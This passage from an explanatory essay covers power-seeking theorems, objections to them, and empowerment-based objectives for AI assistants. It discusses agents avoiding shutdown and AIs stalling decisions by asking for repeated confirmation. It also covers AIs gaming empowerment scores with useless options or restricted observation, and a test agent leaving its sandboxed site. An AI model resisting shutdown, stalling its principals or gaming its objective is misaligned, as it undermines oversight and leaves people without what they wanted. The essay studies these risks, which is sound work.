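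The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the right side contains a copy of the left, so that everything the agent could end up doing on the left has a similar counterpart on the right. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make it optimal to go right as to go left. If the right side also offers something extra that could be the best outcome, then for at least one reward function, more rearrangements favour going right than left.

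The proof starts with any rearrangement of rewards under which left is strictly better. Exchanging the rewards on the left with those of the matching states on the right makes right strictly better. Different rearrangements lead to different swapped ones, so right is strictly better under at least as many rearrangements as left is.

The usual models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could settle, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. Dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible states, so for most reward functions the best long-run policy avoids the nearest ghost.

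This main result concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every discount factor, but it requires a more exact match between the two sides. They also warn that a theorem about where an agent ends up does not show how it gets there. In one of their examples, moving to a state with more POWER would be a detour under most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, and a few very high values can raise an average.

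### Thorstad's objection

Turner and colleagues suggest that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to this kind of inference, though not to the mathematics. Anyone who argues that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI systems are likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

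The theorem shows that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Whether they also favour disempowering people is a separate question, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Thorstad also objects that designers do not assign rewards at random, so counting how many rearrangements of the rewards favour an action gives only weak evidence about what an actual system will do. For example, an agent might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but it does not follow that an agent with a moderate grasp of morality is likely to attack her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to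 find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

His most ingenious argument replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with two doors, suppose the left door led to ten dreaming rooms instead of one. Going left would then be optimal in ten of every 13 rearrangements.

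Thorstad thinks either answer to this case is awkward for anyone who relies on the theorem. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and treat them as one, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. If it would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

As with human power, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities. Thorstad's objection seems like a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still shows that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, since an arbitrary goal is often enough.

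*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the older claim using a more general theory of decisions. It argues that results about instrumental convergence predict an agent's behaviour better the more chance the agent has of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It does not defend the whole case that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor a leading informal argument establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support that case.

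### Choices that end the ability to choose

The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem keep their options open in order to use them. The agent with two doors goes right, finds the room with a reward of 0.9 and stays there. An AI whose only objective is to maintain people's ability to reach goals has no such further purpose, so it is less clear that its objective would favor anyone settling on anything.

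Reversible choices cause little trouble for the measure. If the person in the hallway enters A and can come back out, their human power falls from 2.08 to 1.92 bits and recovers when they leave. But if every door locks permanently behind whoever enters, entering A achieves the goal and reduces the person's power to 0 bits, while someone who stays in the hallway undecided for life keeps all 2.08 bits.

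The AI could not preserve that score by barring the doors, because capability depends on how the AI will behave. If the AI will never let the person through, their capability for every room is 0, and their power in the hallway is also 0 bits.

The score doesn't reflect whether a person ever uses their options or gets anything from them. If the AI talked the person out of wanting any of the rooms, they would stay in the hallway and still have 2.08 bits, because the formula considers what they would do if they did want A. The future-task reward described earlier is less exposed to this problem because it is added to a reward for completing a present task, whereas Heitzig and Potham's proposal rewards human power alone.

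### How often should an AI ask for confirmation?

The AI might also stall by repeatedly asking people whether they are sure, which would keep the choice open longer. Heitzig and Potham examine this with a small model in which a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and neither can be undone. The AI first commits to a number *k*, and will act once the person has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times. Each order or confirmation takes one step, and at every step the person makes a mistake with probability ε. If they fail to confirm, the process starts again.

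Suppose that ε is 10 per cent, γ is 0.99 and *k* is 2, meaning one order and one confirmation. The person gets both steps right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They get both wrong with probability 0.01, in which case the AI does the wrong thing. With the remaining probability of 0.18, the order and the confirmation don't match and they have to start again. Each round takes two steps and so brings in a discount of 0.99², or 0.98. The capability *C* for the outcome they want therefore satisfies

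*C* = 0.98 × (0.81 + 0.18 × *C*),

which gives *C* ≈ 0.964. The same calculation for other values of *k* gives the following results, where human power covers the two goals A and B at ζ = 2.

| *k* | Chance of ending with the wrong action | Average number of steps | Capability | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
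| 4 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The best choice is to ask for confirmation once. A second confirmation would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, but they are already so rare that the extra delay would outweigh the benefit. If the person is less patient, with γ at 0.9, the AI should obey the first order without asking for confirmation.

With γ at 0.99, the best *k* rises and then falls as the person's error rate increases. It is 1 at an error rate of 1 per cent, 2 at 10 per cent, 3 at 20 per cent, 2 at 48 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. Someone who answers almost at random will often fail to confirm a correct order, so more questions mostly add delay. Heitzig and Potham observe that an AI that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask at all, because empowerment does not allow for mistakes.

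They say that the AI will eventually obey because the person could not otherwise attain the goal. In the model, *C* approaches 0 as *k* grows, and an AI that kept asking forever would leave the person unable to bring about either A or B. Keeping a choice open therefore adds to human power only while the person can still use that choice to reach a goal.

However, the proof relies on two important assumptions. One is that the AI has made a binding commitment in advance. Suppose it had not, and that the person has just ordered A and confirmed it. If the AI does A, then A holds and B is out of reach, so the person's power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If it asks for one more round, and will obey after that, their power is still about 0.89 bits. The AI will have the same reason to delay after that round. In another of Heitzig and Potham's results, an AI that can make binding commitments does so, because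 people can plan better when they know how it will behave. But it commits only to what it would have done anyway, so the commitment would not stop an AI that was inclined to stall.

Heitzig and Potham assume that every process ends, so an AI without a commitment would eventually have its last chance to act. Its choice then depends on how it counts goals that already hold. If the only candidate goals are A and B, as in the proof, doing nothing leaves the person with no attainable goal, and so with a power of minus infinity. Doing A gives the person 0 bits of power, so the AI obeys. But Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to some goal, so "still undecided" has to be a goal too. The person then has 0 bits whether or not the AI acts, and the AI has no reason to prefer obeying.

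The other assumption is that the AI is completely impatient and cares only about the person's power just after it chooses *k*. If it also cared about their power later, it would have a reason to ask more often. Moving from *k* = 2 to *k* = 3 lowers the person's power at the start by less than 0.02 bits and keeps the choice open for 4.1 steps on average instead of 2.4. With A and B as the only goals, there is a limit to how far the AI would raise *k*. At *k* = 12 the capability for each goal falls to 0.69, and the person's power before the choice is below the 0 bits they would have after it. If "still undecided" also counts as a goal, their power before the choice is always above 0 and the limit disappears.

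Leaving out goals that already hold would make the stalling worse. Once the AI did A, the person would have no unachieved goal within reach, and their power would drop to minus infinity. An AI trying to keep the score high would therefore do almost anything to avoid finishing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopted this convention to measure what an observer can learn, and they do not claim that any of the quantities they study is by itself a safe objective for an AI.

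## Do higher empowerment and human power mean that more goals are achieved?

With some qualifications, a person with more human power will reach their goals more often. Higher empowerment does not guarantee this, because a person can have a lot of it and still be unable to get anything they want.

Suppose a person pursues one goal, which is equally likely to be any of *N* candidates. Without discounting, their chance of success is the average of their capabilities. When the exponent ζ is 1, human power *I* is the logarithm of the sum of those capabilities, so the chance of success is exactly 2^*I*/*N*. For example, a person who can enter three of four rooms has 1.58 bits of power and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. When ζ is larger, 2^*I*/*N* is a lower limit on the success rate, because raising a capability between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

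The main qualification is that people don't draw their goals at random. Someone who wants the fourth room never succeeds, however many others are open. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, more power can also go with less success. A person who is certain to reach one of four goals and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a second has 0.01 bits of power and averages a 27.5 per cent chance of success across the four goals. A person with a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of the four has 0 bits but a 50 per cent average.

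The connection with empowerment is less direct. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues establish it through a further quantity, which they call goal revelation.

### What an observer could learn

Goal revelation is how many bits an observer of events could learn about which goal a person was pursuing. It is the mutual information between the goal *G* and the trajectory ξ (the Greek letter xi):

goal revelation = *I*(*G*; ξ) = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* | ξ).

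If four goals are equally likely, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, so revelation cannot exceed 2 bits. It reaches 2 bits if the person walks straight into the room they want. It is 0 if the person acts the same way whatever their goal, or if nothing they do makes any difference.

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from human power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence that behaviour generates ≤ empowerment.

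The floor is calculated from human power but is a different quantity. To compare the four, suppose the person in the hallway has one attempt to enter the room they want, and B's door jams one time in five. The candidate goals are the four rooms, ζ is 1, and there is no discounting.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from human power | The least an observer must be able to learn, given how often the person succeeds | 1.63 bits |
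| Goal revelation | What an observer could learn about the goal | 2 bits |
| Influence that behaviour generates | How much the person's actual choices affect events | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | How much the person's choices could affect events | 2.18 bits |

### Guessing the goal from the outcome

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they reached. If the person reached none of the goals, the observer names one fixed in advance. This observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. In the example, the person succeeds every time with three of the rooms and 80 per cent of the time with B, an average of 95 per cent. The observer is therefore wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

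Someone who nearly always guesses correctly can't have much uncertainty left. Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, makes this precise. If the observer is wrong with probability *e*, then

remaining uncertainty ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* × log₂(*N* − 1).

Here *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term covers the case where the guess is wrong and the goal could be any of the other *N* − 1. With *e* = 0.05 and four goals, the limit is 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.37 bits, so the observer must have learned at least 2 − 0.37 = 1.63 bits.

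A cleverer observer would learn the full 2 bits. Only B's door jams, so anyone still in the hallway must have been trying to enter B. The simple rule doesn't use this inference, so the floor is lower than the amount of information actually revealed.

As long as human power is at least 0, the minimum amount of revelation rises with human power, and it reaches log₂ *N* when the person is certain of attaining any goal. An AI that increases human power therefore raises this minimum, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily increase the actual amount of revelation.

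Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that all candidate goals are equally likely, that the person keeps the same goal throughout a fixed number of steps, that the AI does not know the goal, and that everyone can see the whole state. They also assume that no goal holds at the start and that no trajectory satisfies two goals. To meet this last condition, they count only the first goal a person reaches, so someone who passes through A on the way to B counts as having failed to reach B. They describe this as a device for the analysis and do not claim that people care about the order. This way of counting makes the floor lower than it needs to be, but still valid. They also derive a bound that allows goals to overlap and that an operator could estimate from usage logs.

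### Why revelation cannot exceed influence

A person's goal affects events only through what the person does, so events cannot contain more information about the goal than the person's behaviour passes to them. This is the second inequality in the chain, and it follows from a theorem by Massey for channels with feedback.

The feedback makes the proof harder because people react to what happens. Suppose a person hopes a coin will land on a particular side, and cheers if it does. If we hear a cheer and know the person wanted heads, we can infer that the coin landed heads, although the person's wishes had no effect on it. The usual argument fails here because it assumes that once we know the actions, knowing the goal gives us no more information about events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by using directed information, which counts only what actions contribute to later events.

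Behaviour can also have effects that the goal doesn't explain, for example because a person experiments or makes mistakes. The menu with 50 options described earlier is an extreme case. The person's choice fully determines the outcome, and every option gets chosen equally often overall, so the behaviour has log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits of influence. But the person picks the option they want only 13 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other options. An observer therefore learns only 0.20 bits about the goal. The other 5.44 bits are influence that the person did not use to pursue a goal.

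Even a person who makes no mistakes may reveal little about their goal. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit from the behaviour. Someone who wants water and someone who wants food may both walk to the kitchen, and an observer who sees only the walk can't tell which of the two a person wants.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the most influence that any way of behaving could generate, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways. In the hallway example, empowerment is a little higher than actual influence partly because a person who always heads for a room never uses the option of standing still.

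Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI model Claude carried out the derivations and drafted the text, while one of them directed the work. The paper is a preprint, so caution makes sense, but the proofs are short and apply standard results.

### Seven switches and four doors

Two counterexamples show that the chain doesn't hold in reverse. In the first, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven switches that nobody cares about. An AI can either make the switches work and keep the doors shut, or make the doors work and disable the switches.

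If the switches work, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step. That gives eight options per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one. That gives only 13 possible histories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
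|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person could then never reach the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any number of steps whenever the switches outnumber the goals. The difference in empowerment grows without limit as the AI adds switches or steps.

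The result does not depend much on the details. If people could leave the rooms and go anywhere at each step, the doors would give 125 histories, or 6.97 bits, which is still less than 9. If empowerment counted only the final state, as in the original definition, the switches would give 6 bits and the doors 2.32.

Working switches would score 0 bits if the sensor recorded only which room the person is in, but the designer would need to know that people want rooms and have no use for switches before choosing that sensor. Human power gives the right answer because the list of candidate goals already contains that knowledge. If the list included every final pattern of switches, human power would also be higher for the switches, by 6 bits to 2. So the example is a strong argument against using empowerment without any information about goals, but it doesn't show that human power works without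 a good list.

### Buttons connected to the wrong doors

The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. Each of two buttons opens a different door 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. A person who wants door A open presses button A. The outcome identifies the person's goal nine times out of ten, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the button marked A opens B and the button marked B opens A. The person still presses A when they want A, but gets only B or nothing. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, because they can infer from an open B that the person wanted A. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, and the floor calculated from human power falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

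If the person can do nothing but press one of the buttons, their empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either wiring, because the swap does not change how much the buttons affect events. An AI that maximised either quantity would therefore have no reason to put the wires back. More generally, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure can guarantee any level of success if it stays the same when the labels on goals are swapped.

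The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the wrong button. In practice most people would notice after a few attempts and adapt, and their human power would then recover if the model of their behaviour is accurate. People are less likely to correct the mistake when they make a choice only once or can't easily see what their action did.

AI researchers use the same quantity to train agents that invent their own skills. The labels for those skills are arbitrary, so swapping two of them does no harm. But when the labels stand for what a person wants, swapping them gives the person the wrong thing.

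### Fifty thousand random situations

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both counterexamples to make the measures disagree. To see what happens in more ordinary cases, they simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, each a candidate goal. The program drew the probabilities linking actions to outcomes at random. The person chose once, taking the action most likely to bring about their goal. ζ was 1 and there was no discounting.

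The order in the theorem held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and ended with 1.83. Of that, 1.69 bits came from chance in the outcomes, and the other 0.14 bits remained because the best action was sometimes the same for two different goals.

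Kendall's τ (tau) compares how two of the measures rank states. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average Kendall's τ | Agree on the best of 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | Not reported |

The floor rises with human power, so both rank states in the same order. The last row therefore compares empowerment with human power. A τ of 0.581 means that the two measures put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

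The measures agreed on the best state about half the time, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as close to a coin flip. This is well above chance, because two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2 per cent of the time. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. In these environments, an AI that chose the best state by one measure would usually do well by another.

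However, the set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is something the person might want, so there is nothing like the useless switches. All the buttons are connected to the right doors, and the person makes no mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that adding either the useless switches or the swapped wires could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, and real life has far more outcomes than they did, most of which don't matter to anyone. With three outcomes and four actions, τ between empowerment and revelation was 0.863, but with eight outcomes and 12 actions it was 0.700.

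### When human power is larger than empowerment

In the simulation, average human power was 1.23 bits, about twice the average empowerment. This is consistent with the chain, in which empowerment comes last, because the chain contains only the floor, and human power itself can be larger than empowerment.

The inequality described earlier for ζ = 2 has a simpler form at ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that human power is then never smaller than empowerment, provided that the person makes a single choice without mistakes and each possible outcome is a separate goal. In the proof, *m*(*y*) is the highest probability with which any action brings about outcome *y*, and *Z* is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes.

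1. Human power is log₂ *Z*, because a person who makes no mistakes takes the best action for each goal.
2. Dividing every *m*(*y*) by *Z* gives a probability distribution *q*. No action makes any outcome more than *Z* times as likely as it is under *q*.
3. Mutual information is the average of log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)]. Replacing *p*(*y*) with any other distribution, such as *q*, cannot lower this average.
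4. With *q*, the average is at most log₂ *Z*. This is true however often the person takes each action, so it is also true of the maximum, which is empowerment.

Human power can be much larger than empowerment when outcomes are mostly due to chance. Suppose one action leads to A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and another action does the reverse. The person can get whichever outcome they want 60 per cent of the time, so human power is log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits. Empowerment is only 0.03 bits, because an observer can infer very little from the outcome about which action the person took. Most of that 60 per cent is luck, since the person would have got what they wanted half the time without trying.

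The inequality fails for people who make mistakes. If four options each lead with certainty to a different outcome, empowerment is 2 bits. A person who chooses among them at random reaches any particular goal a quarter of the time, so their human power is 0 bits. On the menu with 50 options, empowerment is 5.64 bits, but human power at ζ = 1 is only 2.71 bits. Because only human power takes mistakes into account, Heitzig and Potham say that empowerment corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational actors.

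The inequality also fails if some outcomes aren't candidate goals. With the board of switches, empowerment is 9 bits, but the person cannot reach any goal, so their human power is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for situations with several choices in a row.

### Estimating the empowerment of AI agents

Researchers have also measured whether empowerment correlates with success in practice, though in AI systems rather than people. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) studied language models that act step by step in games, on websites and with software tools. Developers usually evaluate such agents by counting how many assigned tasks they complete, but good tasks take a lot of work to write and cover only a few goals. Song and colleagues proposed empowerment as an additional measure of general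 ability that doesn't require a list of goals.

They measured what they call effective empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action affects later states when it behaves as it normally does. This is closer to "influence that behaviour generates" in the chain above than to empowerment itself, which is the maximum over all possible ways of behaving. The measure depends on the agent's skill as well as its surroundings.

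The main difficulty is that these agents see and write text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts how often each sentence follows each action would treat them as different. The method, called EELMA, works around this:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state end up close together.
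2. A neural network learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch of 256. It does this once using only the present observation, and once using the present observation and the action.
3. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action helps to predict what comes later.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three rods. Both are simple enough for effective empowerment to be calculated directly, and the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and those calculations was between 0.80 and 0.94. When a language model reworded the descriptions, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

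In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. When agents were not asked to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle. The rules had not changed, so the agents could in principle have had as much influence as before, but they no longer used it well.

### Websites and customer service

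For a more realistic test, Song and colleagues used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, none of which was among the strongest models by 2026. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could move around the shop well enough but were limited by their ability to reason about prices.

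In these figures, reward counts for less the longer an agent takes, so it is not the same as the number of goals achieved. The results for OpenAI's three models on the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site, show how much this difference matters.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
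| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks, o3, had the lowest effective empowerment. It earned less reward than GPT-4o because it needed more steps, about 20 per successful task instead of 14. The difference between o3's 18 successes and GPT-4o's 15 could easily be due to chance. The difference between o3 and GPT-4o-mini is less likely to be due to chance, because o3 completed more than three times as many tasks, with slightly lower effective empowerment.

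Qwen had fairly high empowerment on the same site but did badly at the tasks. It had plenty of influence over which pages it saw, but in 43 of 106 attempts it left the imitation site for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit.

Song and colleagues found a different failure in τ-bench, which tests agents that use software tools to do customer-service tasks. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28 to 34 per cent of the time, effective empowerment rose with size from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and reward also rose. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, effective empowerment fell as size increased. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid request and received many kinds of error message, which EELMA recorded as influence.

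When Song and colleagues pooled all the results from WebArena, the correlation between empowerment and reward dropped to 0.39. In τ-bench it was 0.71, but this was based on only six data points. Simpler measures did worse. The variety of states an agent visited had a correlation of 0.16 with reward in WebArena and −0.71 in τ-bench, because the weakest agents often behaved most erratically.

Effective empowerment also reflected a gain in ability before the agent had completed any task. In a version of the shop's administration site without automatic login, the agent had to find a username and password and enter them. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Average effective empowerment was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the estimate.) Logging in earns no reward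 by itself, but it gives the agent control over much more of the site.

### Comparing agents and comparing situations

The correlations don't show that empowerment can replace a measure of success. When researchers compare several agents on the same website, the agents differ mainly in skill. A skilled agent knows which buttons do something and also completes more tasks, so skill raises both scores. An AI that is supposed to help a particular person instead chooses between situations that offer different options, such as working switches or working doors, while the person's skill stays roughly the same. The correlation between agents doesn't show that the person will succeed more often in the situation with more empowerment.

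The WebArena results include some comparisons of this second kind, because the same model worked on several sites. On the Reddit imitation, GPT-4o had more effective empowerment than on the administration site (0.71 bits compared with 0.46) but earned less reward (0.054 compared with 0.069). This is weak evidence because the two sites had different tasks, but it fits the lower correlation in the pooled results.

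A theorem that Song and colleagues adapted from earlier work on AI assistants supports the expectation that empowerment and success go together. For an agent that cares enough about the distant future, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times its expected reward, where the reward includes a bonus for varied behaviour. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached, that the agent is more likely to take actions that bring more reward, and that reward is spread at random over all states without favouring any of them. The last assumption excludes the case of the switches by definition, since it makes each pattern of switches as likely to be valuable as each room. This assumption is similar to the simulation's condition that every outcome is a possible goal, and it's just as unrealistic for people.

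The agents in these experiments were also trying to complete tasks, and nobody had trained them to raise their empowerment. An AI that maximises the score directly will look for the easiest way to raise it, which could well be more switches. Song and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for empowerment can encourage such gaming, and recommend using it alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

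## What happens when AI assistants are trained to empower people?

Since 2020, researchers have trained AI assistants to increase people's empowerment in simulated grids, video games and a code editor. The people, most of them simulated, usually completed more tasks with an assistant's help, even though the assistants weren't given their goals. But the same training can leave a bystander with less influence, and the experiments rarely measured what people could do after the assistant was gone.

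### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

An assistant that tries to work out a person's goal can get it wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want B and opens only B. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

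Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = general reward + *c* × the person's empowerment.

The general reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid. A simulated person headed straight for a goal square but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks, and it could see them and the person but not the goal. In the harder version, four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a success if the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

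| Assistant | Success rate | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the list of candidates was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information about where they wanted to go, so the person stayed stuck. Maximising empowerment avoided this, but the person needed about two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal. In an easier version, where two blocks trapped the person in a corner, every method succeeded at least 90 per cent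 of the time.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for an assistant that learns while somebody is using it, so Du and colleagues used a substitute that simulates random actions and measures the variance of the final states. This is quick but crude. If a person on a line can reach only positions 0 and 10, the variance is 25, although they have just two options, or 1 bit. If they can reach 4, 5, 6 and 7, they have four options, or 2 bits, but the variance is only 1.25. The substitute also counts random scatter as influence, so Du and colleagues have to assume that noise is small and about the same everywhere. With the substitute, the person on the grid still succeeded in at least 99 per cent of trials, but needed more steps (6.71 in the harder version).

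They then tried the substitute with real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The assistant shared the controls and changed the player's input only when it estimated that the input was clearly worse than the best action. It learned to keep the craft steady, and players' success rate rose significantly. Du and colleagues believed this was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real people.

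In both tests the person's goal was to reach a place, and they might have wanted to reach any of the places the assistant made accessible. Neither test had anything like the board of useless switches, so the results don't show how such an assistant would behave if it could raise the score by offering people influence they had no use for.

### Learning influence from experience

Random simulations become less informative as the world gets larger. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, the influence of a person's normal behaviour. EELMA later used the same principle for AI agents. The assistant was rewarded according to how much knowing the person's action helped the networks predict a randomly chosen later state. If γ is 0.99, that state is about 100 steps ahead on average,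 so an action can count as influential even when its effects take a while to appear.

Myers and colleagues also proved the original version of the theorem that Song and colleagues adapted. In that version, the lower bound on the person's average reward is proportional to the square root of effective empowerment, so an assistant has to quadruple effective empowerment to double the bound.

The theorem averages over every reward function the person might have, so it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal. It also assumes that every state can be reached, which is false for anyone facing an irreversible choice. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct that decision.

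Myers and colleagues compared their method with that of Du and colleagues on versions of the same grid. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly but eventually did equally well. With more blocks (up to ten), it earned much more reward, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant played with a program trained by imitation, and the scores measure the reward the two earned for preparing dishes.

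| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the partner's reward | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Neither of the older methods did noticeably better than a random assistant in any kitchen, so they were weak baselines. The new method earned 21 to 40 per cent more than the random assistant. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot would presumably have produced a dish sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's choice more influence.

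The method requires the assistant to see the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might raise its score without helping anybody.

### When should a coding assistant stop writing?

Programmers who use AI assistants often receive a long suggestion that starts well and then goes wrong, for example because it assumes something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained assistants to write the predictable part and then hand back to the programmer. The training needs only existing programs, with no ratings from users:

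1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text after the cut, given only the code before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together one by one, and keep extending the passage while the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that passage and then stop.

Suppose the next five pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.6. The product is 0.89 after four pieces and 0.54 after five. With a threshold of 0.8, the suggestion ends after the fourth piece and the programmer writes the fifth. The first four might complete a routine line, while the fifth might begin a part that different programmers would write differently.

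The effective empowerment of a programmer's next piece of text is the mutual information between that piece and the rest of the program. This mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the piece, which is close to 0 when the text is almost certain. The programmer therefore gives up almost no influence by leaving such text to the assistant.

But text can be hard to predict without being important. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "result", and the program will work the same way. Ellis and colleagues describe their estimate as rough. It measures how predictable the text is, and no step in the training estimates what the programmer will later be able to do. The method could therefore be a good way to decide when to stop even if empowerment were a poor measure of ability.

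### Simulated programmers and real ones

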